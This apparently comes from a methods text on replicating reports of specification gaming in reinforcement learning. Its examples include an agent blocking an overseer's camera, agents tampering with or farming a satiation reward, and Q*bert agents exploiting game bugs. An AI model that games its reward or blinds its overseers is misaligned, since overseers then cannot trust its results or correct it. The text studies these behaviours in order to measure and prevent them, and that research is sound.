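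*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) points out that even a full paper "lossily compresses" the research behind it, so anyone reproducing the paper has to infer the missing details. A two-sentence anecdote leaves out many more.

### Spreading runs across configurations

A researcher limited to 60 training runs must decide how many configurations to try and how many seeds to give each. The table uses the example in which 1 configuration in 10 produces the exploit in 60 percent of runs and the others never produce it.

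| Configurations | Seeds for each | Chance of seeing the exploit at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 98 percent |
| 30 | 2 | 93 percent |
| 12 | 5 | 71 percent |
| 6 | 10 | 47 percent |
| 1 | 60 | 10 percent |

With one seed per configuration, each run has a 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 chance of producing the exploit. The chance that none of the 60 runs produces it is 0.94<sup>60</sup>, or about 2 percent. With ten seeds per configuration, a productive configuration will almost certainly produce the exploit at least once, but the chance that none of the six configurations is productive is 0.9<sup>6</sup>, or 53 percent. Most of the computing time then goes to repeating configurations that can't produce the exploit.

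Spreading the runs over more configurations never reduces the chance of finding the exploit, as long as the researcher draws configurations independently from the reference distribution and every run uses the same amount of compute. If every configuration had the same 6 percent rate, all five rows would show 98 percent. Spreading also gives a more precise estimate of the average rate. In the example, the standard error is about 3 percentage points with 60 configurations and almost 8 with six.

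However, with one seed per configuration, the researcher can't tell whether the exploit rate varies between configurations. Four exploits in 60 runs would be unsurprising both in the example and if every configuration had a rate of 6 percent. The researcher needs to run several seeds per configuration to distinguish the two cases.

The researcher can therefore work in two stages. The first spreads 40 runs over 40 configurations, which still gives a 92 percent chance of at least one exploit in the example. In the second, the researcher uses the other 20 runs to repeat one configuration that produced the exploit, with new seeds. About 12 of these runs should contain the exploit if that configuration is one of the productive ones, but only about one should if the rate is 6 percent everywhere. The configuration's first-stage run doesn't count toward the second estimate, because the researcher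 chose the configuration for that run's success.

Repeated seeds are necessary even if the original report gives the full configuration and the claim concerns only that configuration. Eimer and colleagues found that a configuration with a low median score sometimes produced an outstanding agent. An anecdote could come from such an unstable configuration, and a rerun with one new seed would then probably not reproduce the exploit, even with the original settings.

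### The competence condition

An agent that has learned almost nothing may be unable to carry out an exploit. Under the competence condition, a run without the exploit counts against it only if the run's configuration can train an agent with the skills the exploit needs.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, March 2026) shows why this matters. It uses a small grid world where a camera watches the agent, and an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. MONA is a training method meant to prevent such multi-step exploits. The agent optimises over only a short period, while an overseer that looks further ahead rewards the actions it approves of.

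In the results that the original MONA researchers released, agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the camera in 91.5 percent of episodes, while agents trained with MONA never did and completed the task as intended in 99.9 percent. Heath confirmed this contrast from the released data, without repeating the full training. He then ran new experiments that replaced the overseer with a learned model. The best of these runs showed no hacking, which might suggest that the learned overseer worked.

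But Heath trained his agents for only 768 to 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original. His best agent did the intended task in 11.9 percent of episodes and usually managed neither the task nor the exploit. Heath cautions that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. He also ran most configurations with only one seed. Training agents by ordinary reinforcement learning for the same number of steps would help settle the question. If those agents didn't block the camera either, we could infer little about the overseer from the lack of hacking.

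Success at the intended task is a poor test of competence. The ordinary agents in the released data completed the task as intended in 7.7 percent of episodes, less often than Heath's barely trained agent, because they were exploiting the camera instead. A test that required 10 percent would reject the ordinary agents and accept the barely trained one. Counting either intended completion or the camera exploit as competent separates them clearly, with about 99 percent for the ordinary agents and 12 percent for Heath's.

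A researcher can also test a configuration by training agents with the same settings in an environment without the exploit, such as Sims's simulation with its settling period, and checking whether they learn the intended task. The researcher should choose a task that requires about as much skill as the exploit. Toppling over takes hardly any skill, so a configuration that never evolves a walker may still be a fair test of whether fallers evolve. A stronger algorithm might even produce fewer fallers, if it finds a gait that is faster than falling.

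Some agents are capable of an exploit but never discover it. To check for this, a researcher rebuilding CoastRunners could start some training episodes inside the lagoon. If boats learn to loop from there but never from the normal starting line, the configuration allows them to learn the exploit, but they have trouble reaching the lagoon. The exploit rate should exclude these diagnostic runs, because the original boat presumably started at the line with the other boats.

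Long training matters for the same reason. In one of Pan and colleagues' Atari experiments, the flawed reward and the true reward rose together at first, and the true reward fell only with further training, as the flawed one kept rising. A scaled-down rerun may stop before that point. Falck and colleagues give their AI agent one hour on a seventh of a graphics processor to replicate a figure, and ask for a faithful smaller version if the full experiment won't fit within those limits. When the result being replicated is an exploit, a smaller version is faithful only if its agents still become skilled enough to use it.

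As with collapsed runs, the researcher should calculate the exploit rate both with and without the configurations that fail the test. Suppose 60 runs on 60 configurations show no exploit, and 25 of the configurations fail the test. The upper limit of the 95 percent interval is 6 percent for the whole distribution but 10 percent for the competent part, which is based on the remaining 35 runs. The second figure is usually more relevant to the story, since an original agent that carried out the exploit must have had the skill to do so.

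### Tuning until the exploit appears

If a researcher responds to several runs without the exploit by changing the learning rate or enlarging the network until it appears, the result can show that the exploit is possible in the rebuilt environment, but not how often it occurs. If every configuration had an exploit rate of 2 percent, someone who tried 60 of them once each would have a 70 percent chance of finding at least one exploit. Reporting only the successful settings would hide the number of attempts and make the rerun another anecdote.

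The settings may also have succeeded because of a lucky seed. Eimer and colleagues used an automatic tuner on Acrobot, a task in which the agent swings up a two-part arm. When they tuned on one seed, the best configurations averaged about 71 on a measure where lower is better. On ten new seeds, the average was 341. Tuning on five seeds didn't help, as the average rose from 79 to 465. A researcher who finds an exploit by tuning therefore has to retest the configuration on seeds not used in the search.

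A researcher who only wants good performance can still bias the exploit rate. Tuning for the visible score optimises the same flawed objective a second time, so it tends to favour settings that lead to exploits. Zhang and colleagues' tuners found the cheetah's rolling gait even though the researchers were only looking for high scores. If the aim is competent agents, it is safer to tune on the intended task in the patched environment and then keep those settings fixed for the test in the original one.

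If the original experimenters tuned for score, the tuning procedure is part of the configuration, and the rerun should include it. The independent unit is then a whole round of tuning with its own starting seed, because agents within a round influence one another. Copying only the final settings isn't a substitute, because the hyperparameter schedules that population-based training found for Zhang and colleagues didn't transfer reliably even to new runs of the same task.

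Eimer and colleagues recommend reporting the range of settings searched, the budget, the selection procedure, and separate lists of tuning and test seeds. A rerun's report should also give the number of configurations tried before the first exploit and say whether the configuration that produced it belonged to the original reference distribution. If the exploit appears only with a network a hundred times larger than any the original researchers could have trained, the loophole is real, but the rerun explains little about how they found it.

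## Fixing the criterion in advance and reading the result

A rerun involves dozens of choices, and the person making them usually cares how it turns out. A researcher who doubts the story can train a small network briefly and look for one exact movement, while one who likes the story can accept any odd behaviour that scores well. Each choice may be defensible by itself, so the researcher should fix all of them before the first training run, along with the verdict each possible result would lead to.

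### How a replicator's choices can bias the result

In *Replicator degrees of freedom allow publication of misleading failures to replicate*, Bryan, Yeager and O'Brien (2019) argue that replicators have an incentive to find no effect, because failing to replicate a well-known result attracts more attention than succeeding. They use "replicator degrees of freedom" to mean the design and analysis choices that let this incentive affect the outcome.

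Their example is a pair of experiments led by Christopher Bryan himself. Surveys that asked people about "being a voter" instead of "voting" appeared to raise turnout by 11 to 14 percentage points. A team led by Alan Gerber tried twice to replicate this result and reported no effect. The first attempt took place before primary elections, nearly half of them uncontested. The second used more prominent elections, but it surveyed some people after they had probably voted, and the analysis controlled for 95 other variables, many of them closely correlated.

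Bryan and colleagues reanalysed the data from the second attempt in 1,200 ways. The effect was statistically significant in 42 percent of these analyses, and when they shuffled the experimental groups at random, only 3.4 percent of the simulations produced as many significant results. When they included only people surveyed one or two days before the election, 216 of 218 analyses were significant, and the two exceptions used the replicators' own set of control variables. This last result is less convincing because Bryan and colleagues settled on those two days after analysing the same data. They also admit that they are not impartial.

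The effect in this example is now in doubt. *Voting behavior is unaffected by subtle linguistic cues* (Gerber, Huber and Fang, 2020) reports a preregistered third attempt, with 2,219 registered voters on the day before the 2016 presidential election. Turnout was 75.9 percent with the "voter" wording and 78.5 percent with the "voting" wording. Based on the paper's standard error, the 95 percent interval for the effect of "voter" is about −6.5 to +1.3 percentage points, which excludes the original estimates and the smaller ones from the reanalysis. But the methodological argument doesn't depend on whether the wording works, since different analyses of the second attempt's data led to opposite conclusions.

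*SimHack* (2026) reports that in reinforcement learning with the same starting model, changing the curriculum, the number of rollouts or the learning rate could markedly change how reward hacking developed during training.

Registering the choices is the obvious safeguard, but Bryan and colleagues point out that a replicator can register choices that make a null result likely. In a rerun of a gaming anecdote, the replicator might choose a network too small to learn the exploit, or define the exploit's signature so narrowly that a minor detail rules it out. Bryan and colleagues suggest two further safeguards.

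The researcher can show the plan to the original experimenters and ask which settings they think matter and whether the behaviour they saw would meet the criterion. The experimenters also have an interest in the result, so their advice need not settle a disagreement. The registration should record their objections, and where possible the researcher should analyse the data both as planned and as the experimenters suggest.

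The researcher can also report every reasonable analysis. For example, three values of a threshold, two rules for labelling a training run and two ways of handling collapsed runs give 12 exploit rates from the same rollouts. The researcher chooses one analysis in advance as the main one and publishes all 12 rates, so readers can see which choices affect the rate. However, no analysis can make up for a poor design, such as training that stopped before any agent could have learned the exploit.

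### What to register

The table lists what the researcher should write down, with invented entries for the CoastRunners boat race.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | At least one training run in ten ends with a looping boat |
| Level of sameness | Same loophole: repeated points from targets that reappear, anywhere on the course |
| Signature and thresholds | At least 12 repeat hits inside the stated circle, with results for 6 and 24 also reported |
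| Coding rules | Two blind coders label undecidable rollouts and a random sample of the rest; a third settles disagreements |
| Unit of counting | The training run, which counts if its final agent loops in more than half of 100 rollouts |
| Configurations | 60, drawn from a written reference distribution |
| Number of runs | 60, one per configuration, with the seeds listed |
| Stopping rule | Every run lasts the same number of steps, and nobody adds runs after seeing a result |
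| Checks | The scripted looper must satisfy the signature, and at least 40 runs must produce an agent that can either finish or loop |
| Failed runs | A backup seed replaces a run lost to a power cut; a collapsed run stays in the main count |
| Amendments | Each has a date, a reason and a note of which results the researcher had already seen |

The seeds need as much care as the thresholds, because a researcher could try 200 seeds privately and register the 60 that suit them. *TypedCSIP* (2026), a study of a legal text classifier, avoided this by generating its 18 main seeds and 12 backup seeds from the hash of an earlier registration. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, and it changes if the file changes. Because the researchers had already deposited the earlier registration, they couldn't have chosen its hash to produce convenient seeds.

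That study also deposited its plan with the Open Science Framework, a public archive that adds a trusted timestamp and keeps earlier versions. A hash without such a timestamp proves less. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) gives the hash and freeze time for one of its plans, but the only evidence for that time is in a private repository, so a reader can check that a copy of the plan matches the hash but not that the plan existed before the results. The study's analysis program also stops if any registered script has changed, which catches accidental edits.

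Amendments are sometimes unavoidable, for example when a simulator crashes on certain bodies. An amendment made before anyone has seen a result does little harm. An amendment made afterwards should keep the original analysis and add a second analysis, labelled exploratory.

### Metoyer's study of satiation rewards

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, November 2026) applied registered behavioural categories to two exploits over four rounds of experiments. Metoyer also reports where the categories went wrong, which makes the study useful here.

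The agents learned with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, in two small grid worlds. In DoorKey-8x8, an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. In KeyCorridorS3R1, it has to find a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball within 270 steps.

Besides the reward for the task, agents received a "satiation" reward based on three needs: to explore, to grasp and to open. Each need starts at 0.5 and grows by a fixed amount per step, up to a maximum of 1. Seeing a new view, picking up an object or moving a door lowers the corresponding need. The drive *D* is the sum of the squared needs, and the reward at each step is the fall in the drive, *D*<sub>*t*</sub> − *D*<sub>*t*+1</sub>. Added up over an episode of *T* steps, everything except the first and last terms cancels:

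total satiation reward = *D*<sub>0</sub> − *D*<sub>*T*</sub> ≤ *D*<sub>0</sub> = 3 × 0.5² = 0.75.

An agent can't earn more than 0.75 this way. Metoyer wanted to know whether this limit protects the reward from two exploits, farming and wireheading. In farming, the agent repeats a rewarded event, for instance by dropping the key and picking it up again. In wireheading, it tampers with its own reward. To make wireheading possible, Metoyer let an otherwise useless action reset all three needs to zero.

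Each training run goes in the first category it fits. It counts as solving if its average success is at least 90 percent over the last tenth of training, as cycle-farming if it has more than 5 rewarded repeats per episode, as prolonging if its median episode reaches the time limit, and otherwise as failing. The order matters, since one run still averaged 5.16 pick-ups per episode at the end of training but counted as solving because it also did the task.

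A run can have a tampering label as well as a category. A "tamperer" presses the reset at least once per episode, and a "tamper-looper" presses it more than 5 times.

#### The reset action

With the reset action, 2 of 80 runs solved DoorKey, compared with 71 of 80 without it. Each group of 80 runs used 20 seeds, each run in four settings. All nine failures without the reset action were farming runs in a single setting. In KeyCorridor, 0 of 20 runs succeeded with the reset action and 20 of 20 succeeded without it.

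The collapse is beyond doubt, but it's less clear that the agents learned to tamper. All 80 DoorKey runs with the reset action received the tamper-looper label. But an agent choosing randomly among its seven actions would press reset about 91 times in a full-length episode, so the threshold of 5 mostly identified long episodes. The share of steps spent pressing reset is a better measure. Its median was between 6 and 27 percent in the four settings, compared with 14 percent for random choice, and the agents' overall behaviour stayed close to random. Metoyer's cautious summary is that PPO failed to learn the task.

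The reward also did not favour giving up the task. After the experiments, Metoyer calculated what an agent could earn by solving the task on 200 sampled DoorKey layouts. The best route to a solution always earned a discounted return of at least 1.46, while the trained agents earned about 0.7. The agents did badly on the stated objective as well as the intended one, which makes them a doubtful case of specification gaming.

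Penalizing each press led the agent to solve DoorKey again. With a penalty of 0.01 per press, 3 of 20 runs solved it, and with a penalty of 0.1, all 20 did.

#### When agents farmed

Farming depended on the task, how fast the needs grew and advantage normalisation. Advantage normalisation is a common setting that rescales the algorithm's estimates of how much better or worse each action was than expected, so that they have a similar spread in every batch. The table gives results without the reset action.

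| Task | Normalisation | Need growth per step | Farming runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | On | 1/160 | 0 of 20 |
| DoorKey | On | 1/60 | 4 of 20 |
| DoorKey | On | 1/40 | 9 of 20, in each of two rounds |
| DoorKey | On | 1/30 | 18 of 20 |
| DoorKey | Off | 1/40 | 0 of 60 in one round, 0 of 20 in the next |
| KeyCorridor | On | 1/160, 1/40 and 1/20 | 0 of 20 at each rate |
| KeyCorridor | Off | 1/20 | 0 of 20 |

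If we had heard "agents farm the key" only as a one-sentence anecdote, one rerun could have suggested that the behavior was nearly universal and another that it was a myth, depending on two settings that few retellings would mention.

The result in KeyCorridor also depends on when in training the repeats are measured. Many agents picked up the key repeatedly early in training, with median peaks of 8 to 28 pick-ups per episode, and nearly all stopped later. A rule that counted any run that ever passed 5 repeats would have labelled most of them farmers. It would also have flagged many agents that received no satiation reward, since their median peak was 5.7.

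Even the agents that kept farming in DoorKey did not clearly gain from it. At a growth rate of 1/20, they averaged between −1.54 and −1.27 in satiation reward per episode, because the two needs they neglected rose to near their maximum. An agent that stood still would have lost 2.25, so farming was better than doing nothing but much worse than solving the task. Whether farming meets a gain condition therefore depends on the registered baseline.

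#### Predictions, corrections and limits

Metoyer registered 94 predictions or tests and afterwards grouped them into 23 hypotheses, 14 of which were supported. A formula meant to predict farming failed, as did the prediction that about 12 of 20 runs would farm in KeyCorridor at the fastest growth rate. Metoyer had also expected agents to keep tampering at a penalty of 0.1, with only 3 of 20 solving the task. Nobody had predicted that switching off normalisation would stop farming, so Metoyer registered that as a prediction for the next round, where it held.

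An appendix lists 13 corrections. In one control condition, the rule of 5 repeats classified all ten runs as farmers, although replays showed that the agents were only prolonging episodes. For three rounds, an evaluation program favoured agents with short episodes. Another correction withdraws a statistically significant result as evidence, because the result compared average success rates of 2.5 and 2.2 percent, and neither group had learned the task.

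Metoyer also chose not to count the cycle-farming label as evidence in runs with the reset action, even though up to 20 of 20 runs in a setting received it. Agents that never learn the task pick up and drop objects by chance during long episodes. In one setting with neither the reset action nor the satiation reward, they averaged more than 5 pick-ups. Discarding a registered category after seeing the data is normally suspect, but here it weakened Metoyer's own case for farming, and the paper still reports the labels.

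Metoyer's method of locking the predictions was weaker than the reporting. Metoyer hashed the predictions from the third round on but recorded the lock times personally, without version control or a timestamping service, so readers have to trust that the prediction files were written before the training runs. The study covers only one learning algorithm and two tasks. The event-detection program missed door movements in the first training episode of each parallel environment, and how much this mattered can't be determined from the surviving logs.

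A follow-up, *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026), fixed the locking problem by publishing its plan in a public repository before the search began. It labels every result as registered, described in advance but not tested, or exploratory. In DoorKey, 4 of 20 runs solved the task when a free reset action was available, and all 20 did when it wasn't. But the threshold for the tampering label was again too low, even though it was registered in advance. It required more than one press per episode, and Metoyer concedes that random pressing would have met it. The random agent used to set the threshold should have episodes as long as those of the worst trained agents.

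### Reading the result

A rerun can end in one of four verdicts.

| Verdict | When it applies | What it does to the original story |
|---|---|---|
| The same exploit recurs | At least one run meets the signature, and the labels survive a check for false alarms | Makes the story more credible, because this objective and environment can produce the behaviour |
| A different exploit of the same kind appears | No run meets the signature, but some agents profit from the registered type of flaw in another way | Supports the general warning about such flaws, but not the reported behaviour |
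| Not seen, with an upper limit on the rate | No run meets the signature, the positive control works and enough agents are competent | Counts against any claimed rate above the limit, but not against a claim that the exploit happened once |
| Uninformative | No run meets the signature, and the positive control failed or too few agents were competent | Leaves the story where it was |

The failed checks make the result uninformative only if the rerun doesn't find the exploit. If the scripted boat can't loop but a trained boat does, the script was bad and the exploit has still recurred.

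A rerun can also turn up a different exploit while setting an upper limit on the reported one. That limit needs careful interpretation, because a boat that learns one exploit may never find the other. If 50 of 60 boats learn some other trick early on, few are left to find the lagoon. The looping rate is still low under that configuration, but it is little evidence of how often boats would loop if someone fixed the other flaw.

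Metoyer's results include examples of two of the verdicts. In KeyCorridor, farming was not seen at the end of training, with an upper limit of 17 percent in each setting. This result is informative because every agent learned the task and the early repeats show that farming was possible. A comparison in DoorKey was meant to test whether a reward that agents can reset is worse than no satiation reward, but it was uninformative because no run in either group solved the task with normalisation off.

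*Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules language models retain during training, records each prediction in a register as passed, failed or unscoreable. A prediction is unscoreable if a validity check fails, and the researchers never convert it into a pass or a failure. Without this rule, a broken rerun could easily be counted as a failure to replicate.

If the researcher has added a claim about frequency, the registration should state which counts would support or contradict it. Suppose the claim is that at least one run in ten ends with a looping boat. With 60 independent runs, 0 or 1 looping boats would contradict the claim, because the whole 95 percent interval would lie below 10 percent. A count of 12 or more would support it, because the whole interval would lie above 10 percent. Any count from 2 to 11 would leave the claim undecided. A researcher who works out this wide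 range beforehand may decide to plan more runs or test a different claim.

Some results will fall just short of a threshold. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) predicted before 16 training runs whether a countermeasure would suppress reward hacking, defined as keeping it below 2 percent late in training. Thirteen of the 16 predictions held. One run expected to succeed ended at 2.19 percent, and the paper reported that it fell just short. Readers may well think 2.19 percent is close enough, and they can make that judgement only because the paper kept its threshold and reported the number.

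### Whether a strict criterion is fair

OpenAI published the boat story to illustrate a problem with reward functions. It reported no rate for the looping behavior and didn't intend its description of the loop as a test for later agents. It can seem unfair to judge the story by thresholds someone else chose ten years later, especially if this leads to a headline saying that a famous example failed to replicate.

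The objection is right about claims the original never made. It is weaker as an argument for a loose criterion, since a criterion that accepts any odd, high-scoring boat can't support the story either. A better answer is to give a verdict on each claim separately. Suppose that 5 of 60 training runs end with a looping boat:

| Claim | Invented result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A trained boat can loop through reappearing targets | 5 of 60 runs do | Supported |
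| Looping outscores a normal finish | All five boats, selected without regard to score, beat the best scripted finish | Supported |
| The agent outscores human players by 20 percent | No comparable group of players | Not tested |
| At least one run in ten loops (the researcher's own claim) | 8.3 percent, with an interval from 2.8 to 18.4 percent | Undecided |

A single verdict would obscure part of this result, because "replicated" would suggest that the 20 percent figure held up and "not replicated" would suggest that no boat looped.

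Judging each claim separately can also introduce bias, because a researcher can split a story into many easy claims and one hard one and then report the total. The registration should therefore also list the claims, separating those taken from the original report from those the researcher added. If only an added claim fails, the title and abstract should attribute that claim to the researcher, not to the people who told the story.

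## A complete criterion for the two Q*bert exploits

Q\*bert is a good worked example because the researchers who reported its exploits later corrected a fact that the signature depends on. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained agents on eight Atari games with an evolution strategy, a simple kind of evolutionary algorithm. In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes, changing the colour of each cube it lands on. When every cube has the target colour, the next round begins. A purple snake called Coily chases the player, who can escape on floating discs beside the pyramid.

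The researchers describe two odd solutions. In the baiting exploit, the agent waits until Coily is next to it and jumps off the pyramid. Coily follows and dies, and the agent collects the points and repeats the sequence. In the blinking exploit, the agent completes the first pyramid but the next round doesn't start. The cubes blink, the agent hops around on them, and its score climbs to nearly a million.

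### What the paper gives

In each iteration, the algorithm makes 798 copies of a neural network and adds random noise to each copy's 1.7 million weights. Every copy plays one episode, and a weighted average of the best copies becomes the next network.

| Setting | Value in the paper |
|---|---|
| Training runs | 3 per setting |
| Best copies averaged (μ) | 10, 20, 50, 100, 200 or 400, with 50 for the main results |
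| Training time | 10 hours on 400 processors |
| Episode limit | 25,000 decisions of four frames each, or 100,000 frames |
| Start of an episode | Up to 30 idle actions, chosen at random |
| End of an episode | Game over, not the first lost life |
| Size of the random noise added to the weights | Not given |
| Seeds | Not given |
| Run that produced the baiting exploit | Not given |

The 0.05 in the paper is the spread of the network's starting weights, though a hurried reader could easily mistake it for the missing noise setting.

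With μ at 50, the three Q\*bert runs averaged 263,242, 16,673 and 5,137 points over 30 evaluation rollouts each. The blinking exploit must come from the first run, because a single rollout near a million points would add more than 30,000 to a run's average, and the other two averages are lower than that. One run in three gives an interval of 1 to 91 percent for the exploit rate per training run. That may be too favourable, because the researchers chose 50 after comparing scores for all six values of μ. They plot scores for the other 15 runs without saying which, if any, contained an exploit. The baiting exploit could have come from any of the 18 runs.

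### What 8 in 30 measures

The network that found the blinking exploit succeeded in 8 of its 30 evaluation rollouts and scored low in the other 22. The notes in liorfuks's *meta_pop*, a copy of the researchers' code that includes a script for replaying the network, also give 8 in 30. The run's average and standard deviation (433,050) are about what 8 scores of 970,000 to 980,000 and 22 scores of a few thousand would produce.

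The 95 percent confidence interval for 8 in 30 is about 12 to 46 percent. It applies to this one network, not to training runs in general.

Anyone with the saved network can measure its exact success rate instead of estimating an interval. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) explains that ALE, the emulator that most Atari research uses, is fully deterministic unless the user adds randomness. The network always chooses its highest-valued action, so only the number of idle actions at the start varies. The published scores support this, since several Q\*bert runs scored exactly the same in all 30 rollouts. There are therefore at most 31 different rollouts, and a researcher can play them all.

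### Does the agent lose a life?

The February 2018 preprint states that the agent loses a life when it jumps, and that killing Coily earns enough points to win the life back. Inverse's *A.I. Uses Evolutionary Algorithm to Find Previously Unknown Video Game Hack* quoted the passage in full, while the BBC's *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game* and Knight's *AI trained to play old Atari games uncovers puzzling Q\*bert bug* paraphrased it. MIT Technology Review's *AI can beat us at games* (2018) stated that the suicide let the agent progress through the game, although the agent stays on the first pyramid.

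Chrabaszcz and colleagues give a different account in the version they published in July 2018. They write that the trick "turned out to be a known bug" and that the game doesn't count the death as a lost life. Lehman and colleagues agree, but Chrabaszcz and Hutter are among their co-authors, so this isn't independent confirmation.

Reports from players of the game support the corrected account, which is almost certainly right. The bug list on the website Atari Compendium credits Tom E. Swingle with finding that a player who jumps off the top of the pyramid to the right, with Coily close behind, loses no life. On 2 March 2018, four months before the corrected paper, a player called FujiSkunk described the same trick in mckafka99's forum thread *qbert infinite points* (2018), writing that the death "won't count against you" and that the trick works every time.

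The signature should test for a jump off the pyramid after which the number of lives stays the same. A signature based on the preprint would test for a lost life followed by an extra one, and would miss every real case.

The Compendium lists the Freiburg agent's trick separately because the agent jumps off to the left from the block below the top. If we define an exploit by its loophole, this is the same exploit as the players' version, since both use a death that the game doesn't count. The log should record which side Q\*bert jumps off. FujiSkunk also describes hopping down across the gap in the pyramid until Coily jumps off alone. That trick shouldn't count, because Q\*bert never leaves the pyramid.

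### Later sightings of the blinking pyramid

Some players at first suspected the emulator, and one asked in LS650's forum thread *ai beats qbert in all new way* (2018) whether faulty emulation was likelier than a bug nobody had ever seen. Glen Sampson then reproduced the bug on his own console by following the agent's moves, pausing for a split second when the level ended, and then moving. According to the Compendium, the same moves without the pause bring out a red Coily, and the next round then begins normally.

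FujiSkunk remembered the bug from earlier play. It tended to appear when he moved the joystick during the end-of-level bonus, always with Coily on the board, but he could never trigger it reliably. Another player recalled seeing it once on a real console. Memories that people post after watching a famous video are weak evidence, but Sampson recorded his attempt. The loophole is in the game itself. But none of these sightings comes from a second trained agent, so they don't help to estimate how often agents find it during training.

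In 2020 a player called ChildOfCv proposed a mechanism in LS650's thread. A countdown at memory address $D0 normally ends the level. If the level finishes while Coily is just above Q\*bert near the bottom, Coily may move two rows instead of one and land in a row that doesn't exist. The game would then keep writing Coily's horizontal position over the countdown, so the countdown would never reach zero. ChildOfCv had not tested this, but a researcher could by blocking those writes once the pyramid is complete and checking whether the next round starts. The signature shouldn't depend on $D0, because the theory may be wrong.

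### The two signatures

*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) detects an exploit in another Atari game, Montezuma's Revenge, in which an agent can repeat a bug for endless reward. It flags a reward as an exploit only if the agent is in the right place, has just made the telltale jump and receives points at the same moment. This detector uses the screen, but for Q\*bert the researcher can read the console's memory, which is more reliable once they have found the right addresses.

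At every frame, the program logs the score counter, the reward, the number of lives, the round, the cube colours, the discs, and the positions of Q\*bert and Coily. ALE has reported lives directly since version 0.5.0, according to the Farama Foundation's *FAQ*. The researcher has to locate most of the other variables by playing the game and watching which bytes change.

One bait is a jump in which all of these happen:

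- Q\*bert leaves the pyramid, and no disc disappears.
- Coily leaves it within 60 frames, or one second.
- The score rises.
- The number of lives is the same when Q\*bert is back on the pyramid.

The condition about discs matters because luring Coily over the edge by escaping on a disc is normal play, and the player doesn't lose a life that way either.

The thresholds below are provisional until the researcher has checked them against random and honest agents.

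| Condition | Baiting | Blinking |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern | At least 5 baits | All cubes reach the target colour, and Q\*bert then makes at least 10 jumps in the same round |
| Failure | The round doesn't change between the first bait and the last | The next round doesn't start during those jumps |
| Duration | The baits span at least half the episode | At least 1,800 frames, or 30 seconds |
| Gain | A higher total than any of 1,000 random episodes | At least 5,000 points within the 1,800 frames |
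| Also report results for | 3 and 10 baits | 600 and 6,000 frames |

The original network scored roughly 980,000 points in just under 100,000 frames, or about 10 per frame. At that rate, an agent would score 18,000 points in 1,800 frames. A threshold of 5,000 therefore allows for a less efficient agent but is still well above what an agent should score during an ordinary pause between rounds.

The blinking rule doesn't require the blinking to last until the end of the episode. The Compendium reports that a player can return to normal play by jumping on the remaining disc, and that reaching the top resets the round. The rule also doesn't require the agent to be on a particular part of the pyramid. Sampson could move only on the bottom two rows, but the Compendium explains how to climb higher.

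A total score can't replace either signature. Before 2018 the best published score was around 24,000, and ordinary learning agents have since passed it. *CoBERL* (2021) reports averages of 34,001 for its own agent and 25,375 for an older one. Those averages don't show whether the agents ever baited Coily. A threshold of 100,000 would exclude these agents but wouldn't distinguish the two exploits, because players can exceed it by baiting alone.

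### Positive controls

For baiting, the researcher records the joystick moves of a person who lures Coily to the top and jumps off to the right, then records the agent's version on the left. Both recordings should match the signature.

The blinking exploit has two controls. One is a recording of Sampson's moves with the pause. The same moves without the pause are a good near miss, and the signature should return no for them. The other control is the original network, replayed from all 31 starts. If its success rate were still 8 in 30, the chance of 30 random starts all failing would be about 1 in 11,000. If every start failed, that would therefore mean the rebuilt environment differs from the original in some way that matters.

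The signature should also return no for the failed attempt whose video the code's notes link to.

### The counter and the frame limit

The game's score counter goes up to 99,999 and then restarts at zero, so a rollout worth 980,000 points would end with about 80,000 on the screen. If the emulator calculates reward by subtracting one reading from the next, each rollover takes 100,000 points off the total. The totals near a million show that the original software somehow avoided this, but a rebuild may not.

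Similar faults have distorted results in other games. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) found that in Asterix, Video Pinball and Defender the emulator sent a reward of minus one million when the score reached a million. An agent that played Asterix almost perfectly could end with a random score. *First return, then explore* (2020) reports having to patch the same fault in Montezuma's Revenge. The Q\*bert scores stopped just short of a million, so a rerun with longer episodes might trigger this fault.

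The researcher should log the raw counter, add 100,000 whenever it falls by more than 50,000 in one frame, and compare the result with the emulator's total reward. This comparison requires a recording in which the score passes 99,999, which the blinking control produces in about three minutes of play.

The score also depends on the frame limit. Knight says the odd behaviour starts about 20 seconds into the video, and points then accumulate steadily until the episode ends at 100,000 frames, or 28 minutes. With a five-minute limit, the same network would earn about 170,000. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) recommends a limit of about 100,000 frames and argues against having none, because an agent can circle forever in games such as Kangaroo. A rerun should keep the original limit. The signature's thresholds apply to a stretch of play, so a moderate change in the limit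 would affect the score much more than the label for blinking.

### Game versions and emulator defaults

The agent played the Atari 2600 version of Q*bert, although the BBC wrote that the researchers used an updated version of the game and Knight called it a PC port. Warren Davis, who designed the arcade original, said he didn't expect the arcade game to behave this way, so a rerun on that version would test something else.

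Modern rebuilds have the same problem. *JAXtari* (2026), a fast and easily modified set of Atari environments, includes a version of Q\*bert with an option to remove Coily. Removing Coily could help test whether a configuration can learn to complete a pyramid. But a rebuild may not reproduce the old program's bugs, so the controls have to work in it first.

Even with the right game, the emulator's defaults can change the experiment:

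- **Repeated actions.** Gym's documentation, which covers a widely used interface to ALE, lists a 25 percent chance of repeating the previous action in its v5 environments. If an exploit needed ten exactly timed changes of direction, all ten would go through on time in only about 6 percent of attempts. The identical scores in the 2018 paper suggest that its agents played without this setting.
- **Frames per action.** The same documentation lists five for v5, while Chrabaszcz and colleagues used four.
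- **Available actions.** Gym's *Qbert* page gives the agent all 18 joystick actions by default, while the Farama Foundation's *Qbert* page for the same v5 environment now gives it six. The paper doesn't state the number, so the researcher has to look for it in the code.
- **Game mode and difficulty.** The Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications* notes that users have been able to change these since ALE 0.6.0. The researcher should record both.

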